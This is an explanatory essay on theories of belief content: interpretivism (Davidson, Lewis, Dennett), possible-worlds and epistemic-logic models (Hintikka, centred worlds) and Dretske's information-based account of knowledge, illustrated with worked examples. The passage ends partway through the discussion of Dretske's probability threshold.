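# Belief and knowledge as information and as sets of possible worlds: the alternatives to interpretivism

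## Belief, content and the interpretivist view

Interpretivism is the view in the philosophy of mind that believing or wanting something consists in being correctly interpretable as believing or wanting it. If the best overall interpretation of a creature includes the belief that it is raining, then the creature believes that it is raining. The main rival accounts start from information and hold that a state of a brain, an animal or a machine is about whatever it carries information about, roughly as the height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about the temperature. Several of these accounts also describe the thing believed as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could be. The choice between the accounts affects who or what counts as a believer and how anyone could tell.

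### What a belief is about

Ana looks out of the window, takes an umbrella and leaves the house. The natural explanation is that she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. Belief and desire are propositional attitudes, or states directed at a proposition. Different attitudes can be directed at the same proposition. Ana believes that it is raining, while her neighbour, whose garden is parched, wants it to be raining.

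In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on identifying such attitudes from the inner workings of AI systems, Chalmers (2025) adds intention, supposition, hope, fear and credence to the list. Credence is the degree of a belief measured as a probability, so Ana might have a credence of 0.9 that it is raining. The attitude matters as much as the proposition. In Chalmers's example, a system represents an earthquake, and it makes a great difference whether the system believes that the earthquake has happened or has the earthquake as a goal.

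The content of a state is how it represents the world, which determines what would make it true. Ana's belief that it is raining is true if rain is falling outside her house, but not if a neighbour's sprinkler is merely wetting her window. One way to model content is as a set of possible worlds. On this model, the proposition that it is raining in Ana's street this morning is the set of worlds in which it is, and her belief is true when the actual world belongs to that set. The worlds in the set can differ in every other respect, from the name of the prime minister to the number of stars.

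On another standard view, as Chalmers explains, propositions are structured and composed of concepts, much as sentences are composed of words. But some states that represent the world do not seem to be structured like sentences. A mouse, for example, may have a map-like representation of the places it has visited, and one can still specify the map's content as the set of worlds in which those places are arranged as the map shows.

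None of this explains why Ana's state has the content it has. Even if the content of her belief is a set of worlds, something about her brain, her movements, her past or the wet street outside must make it the set in which it is raining rather than, say, the set in which it is Tuesday. Chalmers compares the study of language, where semantics is the theory of what expressions mean and metasemantics is the theory of why they mean it. It is part of semantics that "+" means addition, and part of metasemantics that it does so because of how a community uses it. We can likewise ask what belief contents are and what gives a state the content it has. Interpretivism is an answer to the second question.

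### Interpretation from scratch

The American philosopher Donald Davidson set out the programme in a 1973 article, "Radical Interpretation". His teacher, W. V. O. Quine, had earlier imagined a linguist who must translate an unknown language from its speakers' behaviour and the stimulations that prompt it. Davidson's interpreter is in a similar position, since she knows neither what the speaker believes nor what his words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the resulting circle. Suppose the speaker says "es regnet" whenever it rains. If the interpreter knew that he was expressing a belief about rain, she could work out what the sentence means, and if she knew what it means, she could work out the belief. But from what she has seen so far, he may think that rain is a sign of divine anger and be remarking on the anger.

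Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which an interpreter attributes to speakers beliefs that she herself considers true, wherever that is plausible. According to the encyclopedia, the principle combines the assumption that the speaker's beliefs fit together rationally (coherence) with the assumption that in the most basic cases a belief is about whatever in the world causes it (correspondence). If rain prompts an utterance, for example, the interpreter guesses that the sentence is about rain. She tests the guess against what the speaker says and does next, corrects her list of his beliefs, uses it to improve her translations, and repeats the process until both are stable. Any particular attribution can turn out to be wrong, but Davidson holds that charity itself cannot, because interpretation would be impossible without it.

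This interpreter has almost nothing but behaviour to go on. Davidson also allowed her to recognise that a speaker holds a sentence true before she knows what the sentence means, and holding a sentence true is already an attitude. His *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) excludes only detailed information about beliefs and intentions from the evidence. The philosopher Alex Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, a critical study of the view, finds the concession hard to justify, since it is not obvious why an interpreter who may not assume beliefs or meanings may assume this attitude.

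So far this could be a method for field linguists. Davidson turns it into a theory of belief by adding a claim, which Byrne quotes, that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes.

David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, replied to Davidson with a version that dropped the restriction to behaviour. Lewis imagines that we know everything about a man named Karl as a physical system, including his movements, the light and sound he absorbs, the particles that compose him, his physical history, and the causal and counterfactual dependences among all these facts. He calls this body of fact P. The problem is to work out from P Karl's beliefs and desires as we would express them, the same beliefs and desires as Karl would express them, and the meanings of Karl's sentences. Lewis does not think anyone could carry out this task. He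 uses the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question of how far, and by which constraints, the physical facts about Karl settle what he believes, wants and means.

He proposed six constraints.

| Principle | What it demands of an interpretation of Karl |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes what he ought to believe and wants what he ought to want, with allowance for his evidence and training |
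| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his bodily movements |
| Truthfulness | His attitudes fit a convention of speaking truly in his language; for example, he wants not to utter the sentence for "a lion is present" unless a lion is present |
| Generativity | A finite and preferably simple set of rules yields the truth conditions of his sentences |
| Manifestation | His dispositions to speak normally reveal his beliefs |
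| Triangle | His beliefs and desires come out the same in his language and in ours |

Rationalization and charity are the main constraints on belief, and Ana's umbrella shows why Lewis needs both. He wanted to define rationalization using decision theory, so that what an agent does at a given time should have the highest expected utility of all her options, given the beliefs and desires that the interpretation ascribes to her. Suppose that staying dry under an umbrella has a utility of 8 for Ana whatever the weather (it is a nuisance to carry), walking unburdened on a dry day has a utility of 10, and getting soaked has a utility of 0. If her credence in rain is *c*, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 8 and leaving it has 10(1 − *c*), so taking it is better whenever *c* is above 0.2. An interpretation with these desires and a high credence in rain therefore makes sense of her taking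 the umbrella on this occasion, but so does one on which she is certain that the day is dry and likes to be seen with an umbrella.

The principle of charity distinguishes between the competing interpretations. Lewis's improved version requires that some common method of learning from evidence would lead to roughly our beliefs, given our evidence, and to roughly Karl's beliefs, given his, so Karl need not agree with us. It also requires a common stock of basic values that would yield roughly our desires from our beliefs and Karl's desires from his. Ana has just watched water run down the window, and anyone who learns from evidence as we do would conclude that it is raining, so it would be a poor interpretation to say she is certain the day is dry. By the same reasoning, an interpreter should ascribe a mistake to Karl when his evidence would have misled us too.

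Lewis also disagreed with Davidson about where interpretation should begin. Davidson's interpreter starts from the sentences that a speaker holds true and works out belief and meaning together. Lewis thought that this put too much weight on language as an expression of belief. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from all of Karl's behaviour and evidence, treating speech as just one kind of behaviour, and then to work out what Karl's sentences mean. Only the later steps require a language, so the procedure allows a creature that never speaks to have beliefs.

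Davidson and Lewis both asked whether more than one interpretation might be correct. Davidson accepted that it might, and compared this to the way Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the same temperature. Lewis granted that if no interpretation fit the constraints perfectly, several compromises might remain open, and that truth conditions for whole sentences do not fix the meanings of their parts. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still attribute different beliefs to Karl. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, that would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints. Lewis acknowledged that this was a matter of faith by calling it a credo.

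Lewis took the constraints from what he called our general theory of persons, a mass of common-sense platitudes about how belief, desire, evidence and action normally go together. He insisted on excluding scientific findings that go beyond common sense, because a theory that included them would no longer be about belief. He later judged, in Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and that the facts about Karl alone would be the right starting point only if Karl were a unique being.

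### Prediction as the test

Daniel Dennett reached a similar view by considering prediction. *Intentional Systems* (1971) introduced the idea of a system whose behaviour one can explain by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and *True Believers* (1981) gives the fullest statement of the view. There are three strategies, or stances, for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to work out its behaviour from its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance is to ignore the material and assume that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, then which desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those desires in light of those beliefs.

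Dennett's working rule is to ascribe to a system belief in all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief then needs a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. For example, Ana sees drops from a sprinkler on her window and wrongly believes that it is raining, because she believes, correctly, that the glass is wet. The interpreter also starts by assuming that the agent is ideally rational and believes everything that follows from her beliefs, then weakens that assumption as the case requires.

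Dennett builds a thesis on this that he himself calls perverse. All there is to believing that it is raining, he claims, is being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts and whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. An obvious worry is that anything would then count as a believer. A lectern, for example, stays put, just as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that ascribing this belief and desire to the lectern gives us no predictive power, because we already knew it would stay put and chose them to fit. But for people, animals and chess computers, the stance often gives us predictions that we could not get in any other practicable way.

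That reply seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett answers with a story about Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee the exact motions of his fingers as he dials. If that is all they see, they miss that countless other finger motions, by him or by someone else, would have affected the market in the same way. The pattern that unites those motions is there whether or not anyone looks for it. An observer can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective matter. Where the stance doesn't clearly settle what people believe, as when they deceive themselves, Dennett concludes that there is no fact about exactly what they believe.

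Dennett takes seriously the harder case of the thermostat. We can say that it believes the room is too cold, but the same mechanism, attached to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state concerns a certain boiler only because someone has attached it to that boiler. As it gains more ways to detect cold, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuel suppliers, it suits fewer other jobs, until in practice only one interpretation of its states remains. A causal link to the world helps determine content here, as it does in the correspondence half of Davidson's charity. Interpretivists accept that such links matter but deny that they fix content on their own, apart from the overall interpretation.

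### How good the case is

The best argument for interpretivism is that it explains why we can predict people's behaviour from their beliefs and desires. On this view, having beliefs and desires just is fitting the pattern that such predictions rely on. In Dennett's example, an Earthling overhears one side of a telephone call, in which Mrs Gardner learns that her husband is on his way home with his boss and asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that within the hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. A Martian physicist could match this prediction only by calculating the course of every vehicle on the road.

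But this argument has a gap. Suppose Ana's belief is an inner state that helps cause her actions and got its content in a different way, for instance by carrying information about rain. Ascribing the belief to her would then predict her behaviour just as well. Every account of belief has to explain this predictive success, and interpretivists offer one explanation. Byrne searched the writings of Davidson and Dennett for a clear argument that would establish interpretivism and reports that he found none.

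Interpretivism also doesn't require a believer to have any particular internal design. Ana can have a belief about the rain even if no sentence is written in her brain and no single part of it is that belief. Dennett thinks the picture of stored sentences comes from attending too much to creatures who talk, since conversation forces people to put into exact words convictions that were less precise before. He admits that the criterion still constrains what a genuine believer is like inside, because a device as simple as a thermostat could not support a rich interpretation.

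Another attraction of interpretivism is its scope. Interviewed in Imperfect Cognitions' *The Nature of Representation* (2015), the philosopher Robbie Williams says he doubted that the alternatives could extend beyond special cases such as medium-sized objects and their observable properties. He wanted a theory that would also cover the word "of" and theoretical beliefs far removed from perception. Chalmers similarly says that information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use (the effects a state has on further processing and behaviour) do better with abstract concepts but often leave the content indeterminate. He counts interpretivism among the theories based on use, and notes that more and more theorists now combine information with use.

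Byrne objects to this with an example. You are walking alone in a forest and glimpse a rabbit in the grass. You briefly believe that there is a rabbit ahead, but you give no sign of it and have forgotten it by the end of the walk. An interpreter who watched your every movement would have no reason to ascribe the belief to you, yet you certainly had it. If you had met a rabbit hunter a minute later, you would have told him about the rabbit. To ascribe the belief correctly, the interpreter needs to know what you would have done in circumstances that never arose, and an ordinary observer can know this only as far as observing you supports it.

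The objection is a serious problem for any account that models the interpreter on a human onlooker or a visiting anthropologist. It is much less of a problem for Lewis, because his P includes the counterfactual facts from the start. Byrne denies that Lewis is an interpretivist. He reserves the word for the thesis that we can know without investigation that a subject believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to say so, and Lewis was not asking what anyone could find out. Other philosophers use the word more widely. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, lists Lewis with Davidson among those who hold that a subject's mental states are the ones that best rationalise her actions, given certain constraints. The wider use is better for a comparison with informational accounts, because it treats interpretivism as an answer to the question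 of what gives a state its content and includes the strongest version of the view.

### Where worlds and information come in

Critics make two complaints about the terms interpretivists use to describe believers. One, theory-ladenness, is that these terms already assume a contested theory, such as the common-sense theory of persons from which Lewis drew his constraints. The other, psychologism, is that interpretivists describe non-human systems with concepts from human psychology.

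Those who hope to improve on interpretivism have turned to information and to possible worlds, which serve different purposes. Information is meant to explain what gives a state its content. In Chalmers's summary, a state represents something when it correlates with that thing under the relevant conditions. On this view, Ana's state is about rain because, in the right circumstances, she is in it when it rains. This competes directly with interpretivism, which holds that her state is about rain because the best interpretation of her makes it so.

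Using possible worlds to explain what contents are need not compete with interpretivism, as Lewis's work shows. In *Radical Interpretation* he left open whether the truth condition of a sentence should cover every possible world, but elsewhere he treated the objects of belief as sets of possibilities. One can find the best interpretation of Ana under his six constraints and then state what she believes by giving a set of worlds. A possible-worlds account becomes a rival to interpretivism only when something other than interpretation ties her state to those worlds and not to others. Robert Stalnaker, who from 1984 used information for that purpose, has written at length about the contrast with Lewis. In *Lewis on Intentionality*, he describes Lewis's strategy as the most explicit and well-developed internalist one that he knows of, where "internalist" means that it starts from the believer.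 The rain comes into Karl's story as light and sound that reach him, whereas on an informational account the believer's state gets its content from its relation to the rain itself.

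## 1962 to 1979: belief as a set of possible worlds

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave the possible-worlds account its standard form in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). He wanted a logic that would show which claims about what a person knows or believes follow from which others. Its central clause is that an agent believes p in a world *w* if and only if p is true in every world compatible with what the agent believes in *w*. The clause for knowledge is the same, with "knows" in place of "believes". Rendsvig, Symons and Wang (2023), in *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, quote a later paper in which Hintikka states the assumption behind both clauses. To ascribe any propositional attitude to someone is, on this assumption, to divide the possible worlds into those that accord with the attitude and those that don't.

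### Four worlds

Suppose only two facts matter, whether it is raining in Ana's street and whether it is windy there. They can combine in four ways, giving four worlds.

| World | Rain | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no |

A proposition is a set of these worlds. Each world is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 propositions. "It is raining" is {1, 2}, "it is windy" is {1, 3}, and "it is raining but not windy" is {2}. The set of all four worlds is the trivial proposition that it is either raining or not, and the empty set is a contradiction.

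Ana hears rain on the roof and has no opinion about the wind. The worlds compatible with what she believes are 1 and 2, and this set is her belief state. By Hintikka's clause she believes a proposition when her belief state lies wholly inside it, which is true of four propositions:

- {1, 2}: it is raining
- {1, 2, 3}: it is raining or windy
- {1, 2, 4}: it is raining or not windy
- {1, 2, 3, 4}: the trivial proposition

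She disbelieves the negations of these four and leaves the other eight open, including the proposition that it is windy. On this account, she believes the second and third on the list even if she has never considered them. This makes every believer a perfect logician, which Hintikka (1989) acknowledged in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* as an apparently grave objection.

Learning a proposition means intersecting one's belief state with it. Ana looks out and sees the trees bending, so she keeps only the windy worlds in her belief state. Her belief state was {1, 2} and the windy worlds are {1, 3}, which leaves only world 1. She now believes eight propositions instead of four, because each world she rules out doubles the number she believes.

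The rule works only when new information is consistent with what Ana already believes. If someone persuades her that it is dry, the intersection of {1, 2} with {3, 4} is empty. The empty set is a subset of all sixteen propositions, so she believes all of them, including the contradiction. To correct a belief, she has to readmit worlds she had ruled out, which intersection cannot do.

### Counting what Ana learns

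We can also use the four worlds to measure how much she has learned. Carnap and Bar-Hillel developed this measure in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), ten years before Hintikka's book, and published a shorter account as *Semantic Information* (1953). In his new theory of communication, Claude Shannon had measured the statistical rarity of a message and deliberately ignored its meaning. Carnap and Bar-Hillel wanted to measure what we learn from a sentence, and they identified its content with the possible states of affairs it excludes.

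If p(*s*) is the probability of a sentence *s* before any evidence comes in, the amount of information in *s* is log₂(1/p(*s*)). If the four worlds are equally likely, "It is raining" rules out half of them, so its probability is 1/2 and it carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information. "It is windy" then rules out half of the remaining worlds and adds a second bit. "It is raining or windy" rules out only world 4, so its probability is 3/4 and it carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits.

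Carnap and Bar-Hillel use the example of a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old, which allows 64 outcomes. The statement that the first person is a young man and the second a young woman rules out 60 of them. If the outcomes are equally likely, the statement carries log₂(64/4) = 4 bits of information.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel saw that equal likelihood doesn't work as a general theory of learning, though it makes the calculations easy. With equal weights, finding that the first two people are young gives no reason to expect the third to be young, so experience can never teach anyone about the future. Suppose that rain and wind usually come together, so that worlds 1 and 4 have a probability of 0.4 each and worlds 2 and 3 have 0.1 each. "It is raining" still carries one bit. Ana's credence in a proposition is the total probability of her remaining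 worlds where it is true, divided by the total probability of all her remaining worlds. After hearing the rain, she should therefore already have a credence of 0.8 that it is windy, so seeing the trees bend adds only about 0.32 bits.

The measure gives odd results at the extremes. A sentence that is true in every world, such as "17 × 19 = 323" or "it is raining or it isn't", excludes nothing and so carries no information. A contradiction excludes every world and so carries infinite information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this because they did not require information to be true. They remarked that a contradiction "is too informative to be true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) suggests that few readers found the remark satisfying. The philosopher Luciano Floridi later built a rival theory on which only truths count as information.

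### Beliefs about beliefs

What Ana believes varies from world to world. If the roof had been silent, she would have believed that it was dry. Logicians represent this with an accessibility relation, which one can picture as arrows from each world *w* to all the worlds compatible with what she believes in *w*. She believes *p* in *w* if every arrow from *w* leads to a world where *p* is true. She believes in *w* that she believes *p* if every arrow from *w* leads to a world where she believes *p*.

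A second set of arrows represents her knowledge. Suppose Ana can always hear whether it is raining but can never hear the wind. Then she can't tell world 1 from world 2, or world 3 from world 4. The knowledge arrows run both ways within each pair and from each world to itself, but never between the pairs. In world 2 she knows that it is raining, because it is raining in both worlds 1 and 2. She doesn't know whether it is windy, and she knows that she doesn't, because she doesn't know in world 1 either.

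Several conditions on the arrows correspond to principles about knowledge or belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) sets out. The three best-known systems each use a different selection of these principles. S4 and S5 are systems for knowledge and KD45 is a system for belief, so "know" becomes "believe" in the last column.

| Condition on the arrows | Principle | S4 | S5 | KD45 |
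|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself | What the agent knows is true | yes | yes | no |
| Serial: every world has an arrow to some world | The agent never knows a contradiction | yes | yes | yes |
| Transitive: if arrows run from *u* to *v* and from *v* to *w*, one runs from *u* to *w* | If she knows p, she knows that she knows it | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetric: if an arrow runs from *u* to *v*, one runs back | If p is true, she knows that p is compatible with what she knows | no | yes | no |
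| Euclidean: if arrows run from *u* to *v* and to *w*, one runs from *v* to *w* | If she doesn't know p, she knows that she doesn't | no | yes | yes |

Reflexivity separates knowledge from belief. If the street is dry and a sprinkler fools Ana, she is in world 3 or 4, but her belief arrows lead to worlds 1 and 2. No arrow leads back to the world she is in, which is how the model represents a false belief. Belief keeps the weaker serial condition, which guarantees that her belief state contains at least one world, so she cannot believe a contradiction.

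Transitivity is more contentious. Hintikka accepted it for knowledge, arguing that a person who claims to know something commits herself to standing by it whatever she learns later. Timothy Williamson rejects it because observation is slightly inexact. Suppose Ana can judge the height of a tree to within a metre, and the tree is 20 metres tall. For all she knows, it is 19, 20 or 21 metres tall, so she knows that it is under 22. But if it were 21 metres tall, it could be 22 for all she knew. She therefore cannot rule out a world in which she doesn't know that it is under 22, so she knows that it is under 22 without knowing that she knows it.

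Hintikka denied that the relation between worlds must be symmetric. A world in which Ana has learned more than she knows now is compatible with her present knowledge. But her present situation, in which she knows less, is not compatible with what she would know in that world. S5 requires symmetry, so if the relation can hold in only one direction, S5 is too strong. S4 is the standard system closest to Hintikka's own view of knowledge.

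S5 also fits badly with ordinary mistakes. Suppose that a sprinkler has fooled Ana into believing that she knows it is raining. She doesn't know it, because it isn't raining. By the last principle in the table, she knows that she doesn't know it, and since people believe what they know, she believes that she doesn't know it. She now believes both that she knows and that she doesn't, which the serial condition for belief forbids. Together, these principles imply that nobody can wrongly believe that she knows something, which is absurd for people. S5 remains popular in economics and computer science, where theorists often study idealised reasoners or machines.

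In KD45, a common choice for belief, the arrows are transitive and Euclidean, so every world in Ana's belief state has arrows to exactly the worlds in that state. The set {1, 2} therefore determines everything she believes about rain and wind, and about her own beliefs about them.

### Contents without sentences

As with the mouse's map, one can describe Ana's state as {1, 2} without finding a sentence in her head. In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979), Lewis recounts an example from Davidson's teacher Quine, in which a cat chased by a dog wants to get onto a roof. The object of the cat's desire is the class of worlds in which it is on that roof, and the object of its fear is the class of worlds in which the dog has caught it. One can say this without deciding whether the cat thinks of the place as a roof or as the top of a house. One can also assign {1, 2} to the rain-sensor state that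 switches on a car's wipers, although nothing in the car is a word for rain.

Robert Stalnaker argued for this view in 1976. In a passage that Lewis quotes, he wrote that an agent faces various ways the future could go, that desire divides them into those to seek and those to avoid, and that belief determines which are the relevant alternatives. If two contents agree about every relevant alternative, the difference between them doesn't affect what the agent does, so a theory of rational action has no reason to distinguish them. The argument applies to any creature that acts on how things might turn out, whether or not it talks. It establishes less about creatures that talk, since people can accept one sentence and reject another that is true in exactly the same worlds.

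### Two gods on two mountains

Quine also saw a difficulty with worlds that contain many similar cats, dogs and roofs. In one such world, a cat just like this one is on a roof just like this one while another such cat is in a dog's jaws, and it is unclear whether that world belongs among those the cat wants or those it fears.

The American philosopher John Perry found the same trouble in human knowledge. In his example, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads many books there, including a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library. Each book rules out more worlds, but no amount of reading guarantees that he will find out who or where he is.

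Lewis gave a more extreme case. Two gods inhabit one world and know exactly which world it is, so they know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, but not a proposition, because he already knew all the true ones. Lewis concluded that some of what we know and believe cannot be a set of worlds.

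Lewis's remedy was to divide the possibilities more finely. A centred world is a world together with a marked position in it. Quine had marked a point in space and time, and Lewis suggested marking an inhabitant instead. The gods' one world *w* becomes two centred worlds, *w* centred on the god of the tallest mountain and *w* centred on the god of the coldest mountain. Each god's belief state contains both. If a god thinks the two equally likely, finding out which god he is gives him one bit of information, although it rules out no possible world.

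A set of centred worlds amounts to the property that all the marked inhabitants share. On Lewis's theory, believing something therefore means ascribing a property to oneself. Ordinary beliefs are a special case. Someone who believes that it is raining in Ana's street ascribes to themselves the property of living in a world where it is. Lewis called beliefs about one's own place in the world *de se*. They include beliefs about one's place in time, since an insomniac can know every fact about his night and still wonder what time it is. For such cases, Lewis takes the believer to be a momentary stage of the person.

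Decisions show why the finer possibilities are needed. Suppose Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one at Stanford, who must go down to get out, and one in the Widener library at Harvard, who must go up. A world in which both men go down is good for Lingens if he is the man at Stanford and bad if he is the man at Widener, so he has to value the two positions in that world differently when he decides which way to go. Lewis notes that this changes decision theory very little, because probabilities and utilities attach to centred worlds just as they did to worlds.

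Another of Perry's cases concerns a madman named Heimson, who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson's head could be in the same state as Hume's was in every respect relevant to this belief. Yet Hume was right and Heimson is wrong, though they inhabit the same world, where a proposition cannot be both true and false. Perry's solution gives each belief two contents. One pairs the believer with the property of being Hume, so it is true for Hume and false for Heimson, while the other captures what the two men have in common. Lewis thought that this scheme worked but was needlessly complicated. In his view, both men ascribe the property of being Hume to themselves, and only Hume has it. He wrote that the main purpose of assigning contents is to characterise states of the head by their causal roles, so two heads in the same state should receive the same content.

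Lewis's theory also has trouble with some cases. In *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Turner asks when a belief is true relative to a world in which the believer doesn't exist. Turner's belief that there is no world peace ought to count as true in many worlds where he doesn't exist. But it can't be true in any of them if a belief is true in a world only when the believer has the believed property there.

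Stalnaker resisted for a different reason. He wanted contents that people can pass to one another, and self-ascribed properties usually don't pass from speaker to hearer. If Ana says "I am soaked" and her neighbour believes her, he does not conclude that he himself is soaked. In "Indexical Belief" (1981) Stalnaker argued that ordinary sets of worlds were enough after all. In *Our Knowledge of the Internal World* (2008) he used centred worlds to represent a believer's state, but he still held that anyone who is unsure where she is in the world is also unsure which world she is in.

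For the gods, this means that there must be a second world, exactly like the first except that the two gods have changed places. Lewis had anticipated this, and objected that even if the god on the tallest mountain knew he was not in the second world, he might, for all he knew, still be living on either mountain in the first. Stalnaker can answer that a god who doesn't know which mountain he lives on can't know which of the two worlds he is in, because they differ only in who lives where. This answer is consistent, but it requires worlds that differ only in which individual is which, and Lewis's theory doesn't need them.

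### What the clause takes for granted

Whether the possibilities are worlds or centred worlds, something has to determine which of them belong to Ana's state. Hintikka's clause selects the worlds compatible with what she believes, so anyone who applies it must already know what she believes. That is acceptable in a logic, which is used to work out what else is true of Ana once her state is given as {1, 2}. But the conditions of KD45 don't determine her state, because a logician could satisfy them all by drawing Ana's arrows to the worlds in which it is Tuesday, whatever she believes. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure doesn't determine it either, since it applies to the sentences of a language whose words already have meanings.

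Lewis left that choice to interpretation, as he did with Karl. A rival to interpretivism has to explain what connects a state of Ana's head to the worlds in which it is raining, and the explanation cannot rely on what she already believes.

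## 1977 to 1983: Dretske's account of knowledge and belief as information

In 1977 the American philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed that the connection is causal. On his account, a representation is about whatever would cause it if the process that produces such representations were working properly. A tree adds one ring for each year of growth, so the twenty rings in a stump represent an age of twenty years. Likewise, Ana's state is about rain if rain is what produces it when her eyes and ears work properly. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, counts Stampe among those who hoped information could supply the meanings of basic symbols, which logicians' theories of meaning take as given.

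Fred Dretske, Stampe's colleague at the University of Wisconsin, based a theory of knowledge and belief on information in his book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a journal summary printed with critics' commentaries, Dretske (1983) objects to the idea, common among cognitive scientists, that minds impose information on otherwise meaningless events. He holds that information existed before there were any minds, and that minds developed out of it. He wants to explain what the ability to interpret consists in, and why people have it when television sets do not, so an account that begins with interpreters would assume what it ought to explain.

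Causation alone was too weak for this purpose. Suppose Jimmy comes through the front door and causes you to believe that he is home. If his twin brother Johnny might have come in instead, and you can't tell them apart, what you saw doesn't settle which of them it was. Your experience has to depend on whether it was Jimmy, and Dretske found a way to measure dependence in Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication.

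### Three bits and no message

In a later essay, *Epistemology and Information*, Dretske uses an example to explain what Shannon's theory measures. Eight employees have to choose one of themselves for an unpleasant job. They draw straws, Herman loses, and they send their employer a memo with his name on it. The draw reduces eight equally likely possibilities to one, so it generates log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. With sixteen employees, it would generate 4 bits.

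The employer needs to know how much of this reaches his desk. Shannon's theory subtracts the equivocation, E, which is the uncertainty about the draw that remains on average once a memo has arrived:

information transmitted = information generated − E

For a single memo, the remaining uncertainty is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where each *p* is the probability of one of the eight possible outcomes given that memo. E is the average of this uncertainty over all the memos, weighted by how often each arrives. Dretske compares three offices.

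| How the memo comes about | E | Bits transmitted |
|---|---|---|
| The employees always write the true name and the messenger always delivers it | 0 | 3 |
| The employees write "Herman" if the draw picks Barbara, whose health is delicate | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| The messenger loses the memo and writes down a name at random | 3 | 0 |

In the office that protects Barbara, a memo naming Herman leaves two equally likely outcomes, and so one bit of uncertainty. A quarter of the memos name Herman and the others leave no uncertainty, so E is a quarter of a bit. The employer who reads "Herman" there can't know that the draw picked Herman, even if it did. The random messenger may also write the right name by chance, but his memo carries no information about the draw.

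These are amounts of information, and they don't specify its content. Chater imagines someone who shouts "Hurrah!" whenever a coin lands heads and "Oh no!" whenever it lands tails. Each shout carries one bit, as does the answer to any other question with two equally likely answers. In the early 1950s, psychologists measured human performance in bits and found, for example, that people could reliably identify only about five different musical tones, or about 2.2 bits. According to Chater, they lost interest partly because they wanted to know what a mental state represents, and information theory could measure only how much information it carried. Adams, in *The Informational Turn in Philosophy*, suggests that philosophers may have been slow to see a use for Shannon's work because it left out meaning.

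Shannon's quantities are also averages over everything a channel might transmit. The amounts of information in two messages can be averaged, but there is no average of the information that Dretske's grandmother has had a stroke and the information that his daughter is getting married. Dretske therefore kept the conditional probabilities that Shannon used to compute the averages and applied them to one signal at a time.

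### When a signal carries a content

In Dretske's definition, *r* is a signal, *s* is the thing it concerns, F is a property, and *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F if and only if

P(*s* is F, given *r* and *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is F, given *k* alone) < 1.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability that there is petrol in the tank, given the reading, is 1. The drumming on Ana's roof carries the information that it is raining if only rain could be making that sound and she did not already know it was raining.

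On this definition, information is always true, so nothing can carry the information that it is raining unless it is raining. Carnap and Bar-Hillel, by contrast, had allowed a false sentence to be highly informative. Dretske says that misinformation is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck.

The probabilities must also reflect a lawful connection between signal and source. If the thermometer in your living room reads 72°F and your neighbour's living room happens to be 72°F too, the reading carries information only about your room. It would have been different if your room had been colder, whatever the temperature next door. Even a lasting coincidence isn't enough. If all the spheres in some region happen to be plastic, a signal can carry the information that a thing is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic. Information shares this feature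 with belief, since Ana can believe that a man is her cousin without believing that he is Susan's husband, even though he is both.

Dretske had three reasons for insisting on a probability of exactly 1. One was that a lower threshold would let a signal carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction, which he found unacceptable. If 0.9 were enough, for example, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that a thing is F and 0.91 probable that it is G would carry both pieces of information. But if the two are independent, the probability that the thing is both F and G is only about 0.83.

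His second reason is that information has to survive copying. By what he calls the xerox principle, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. The sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, so the sound carries that information too. With a threshold of 0.9, the principle fails. If each copy of a document is 99% reliable and errors never cancel out, the tenth copy is above the threshold but the eleventh is below it, so the eleventh doesn't carry the original's information even though every step in the chain meets the threshold.

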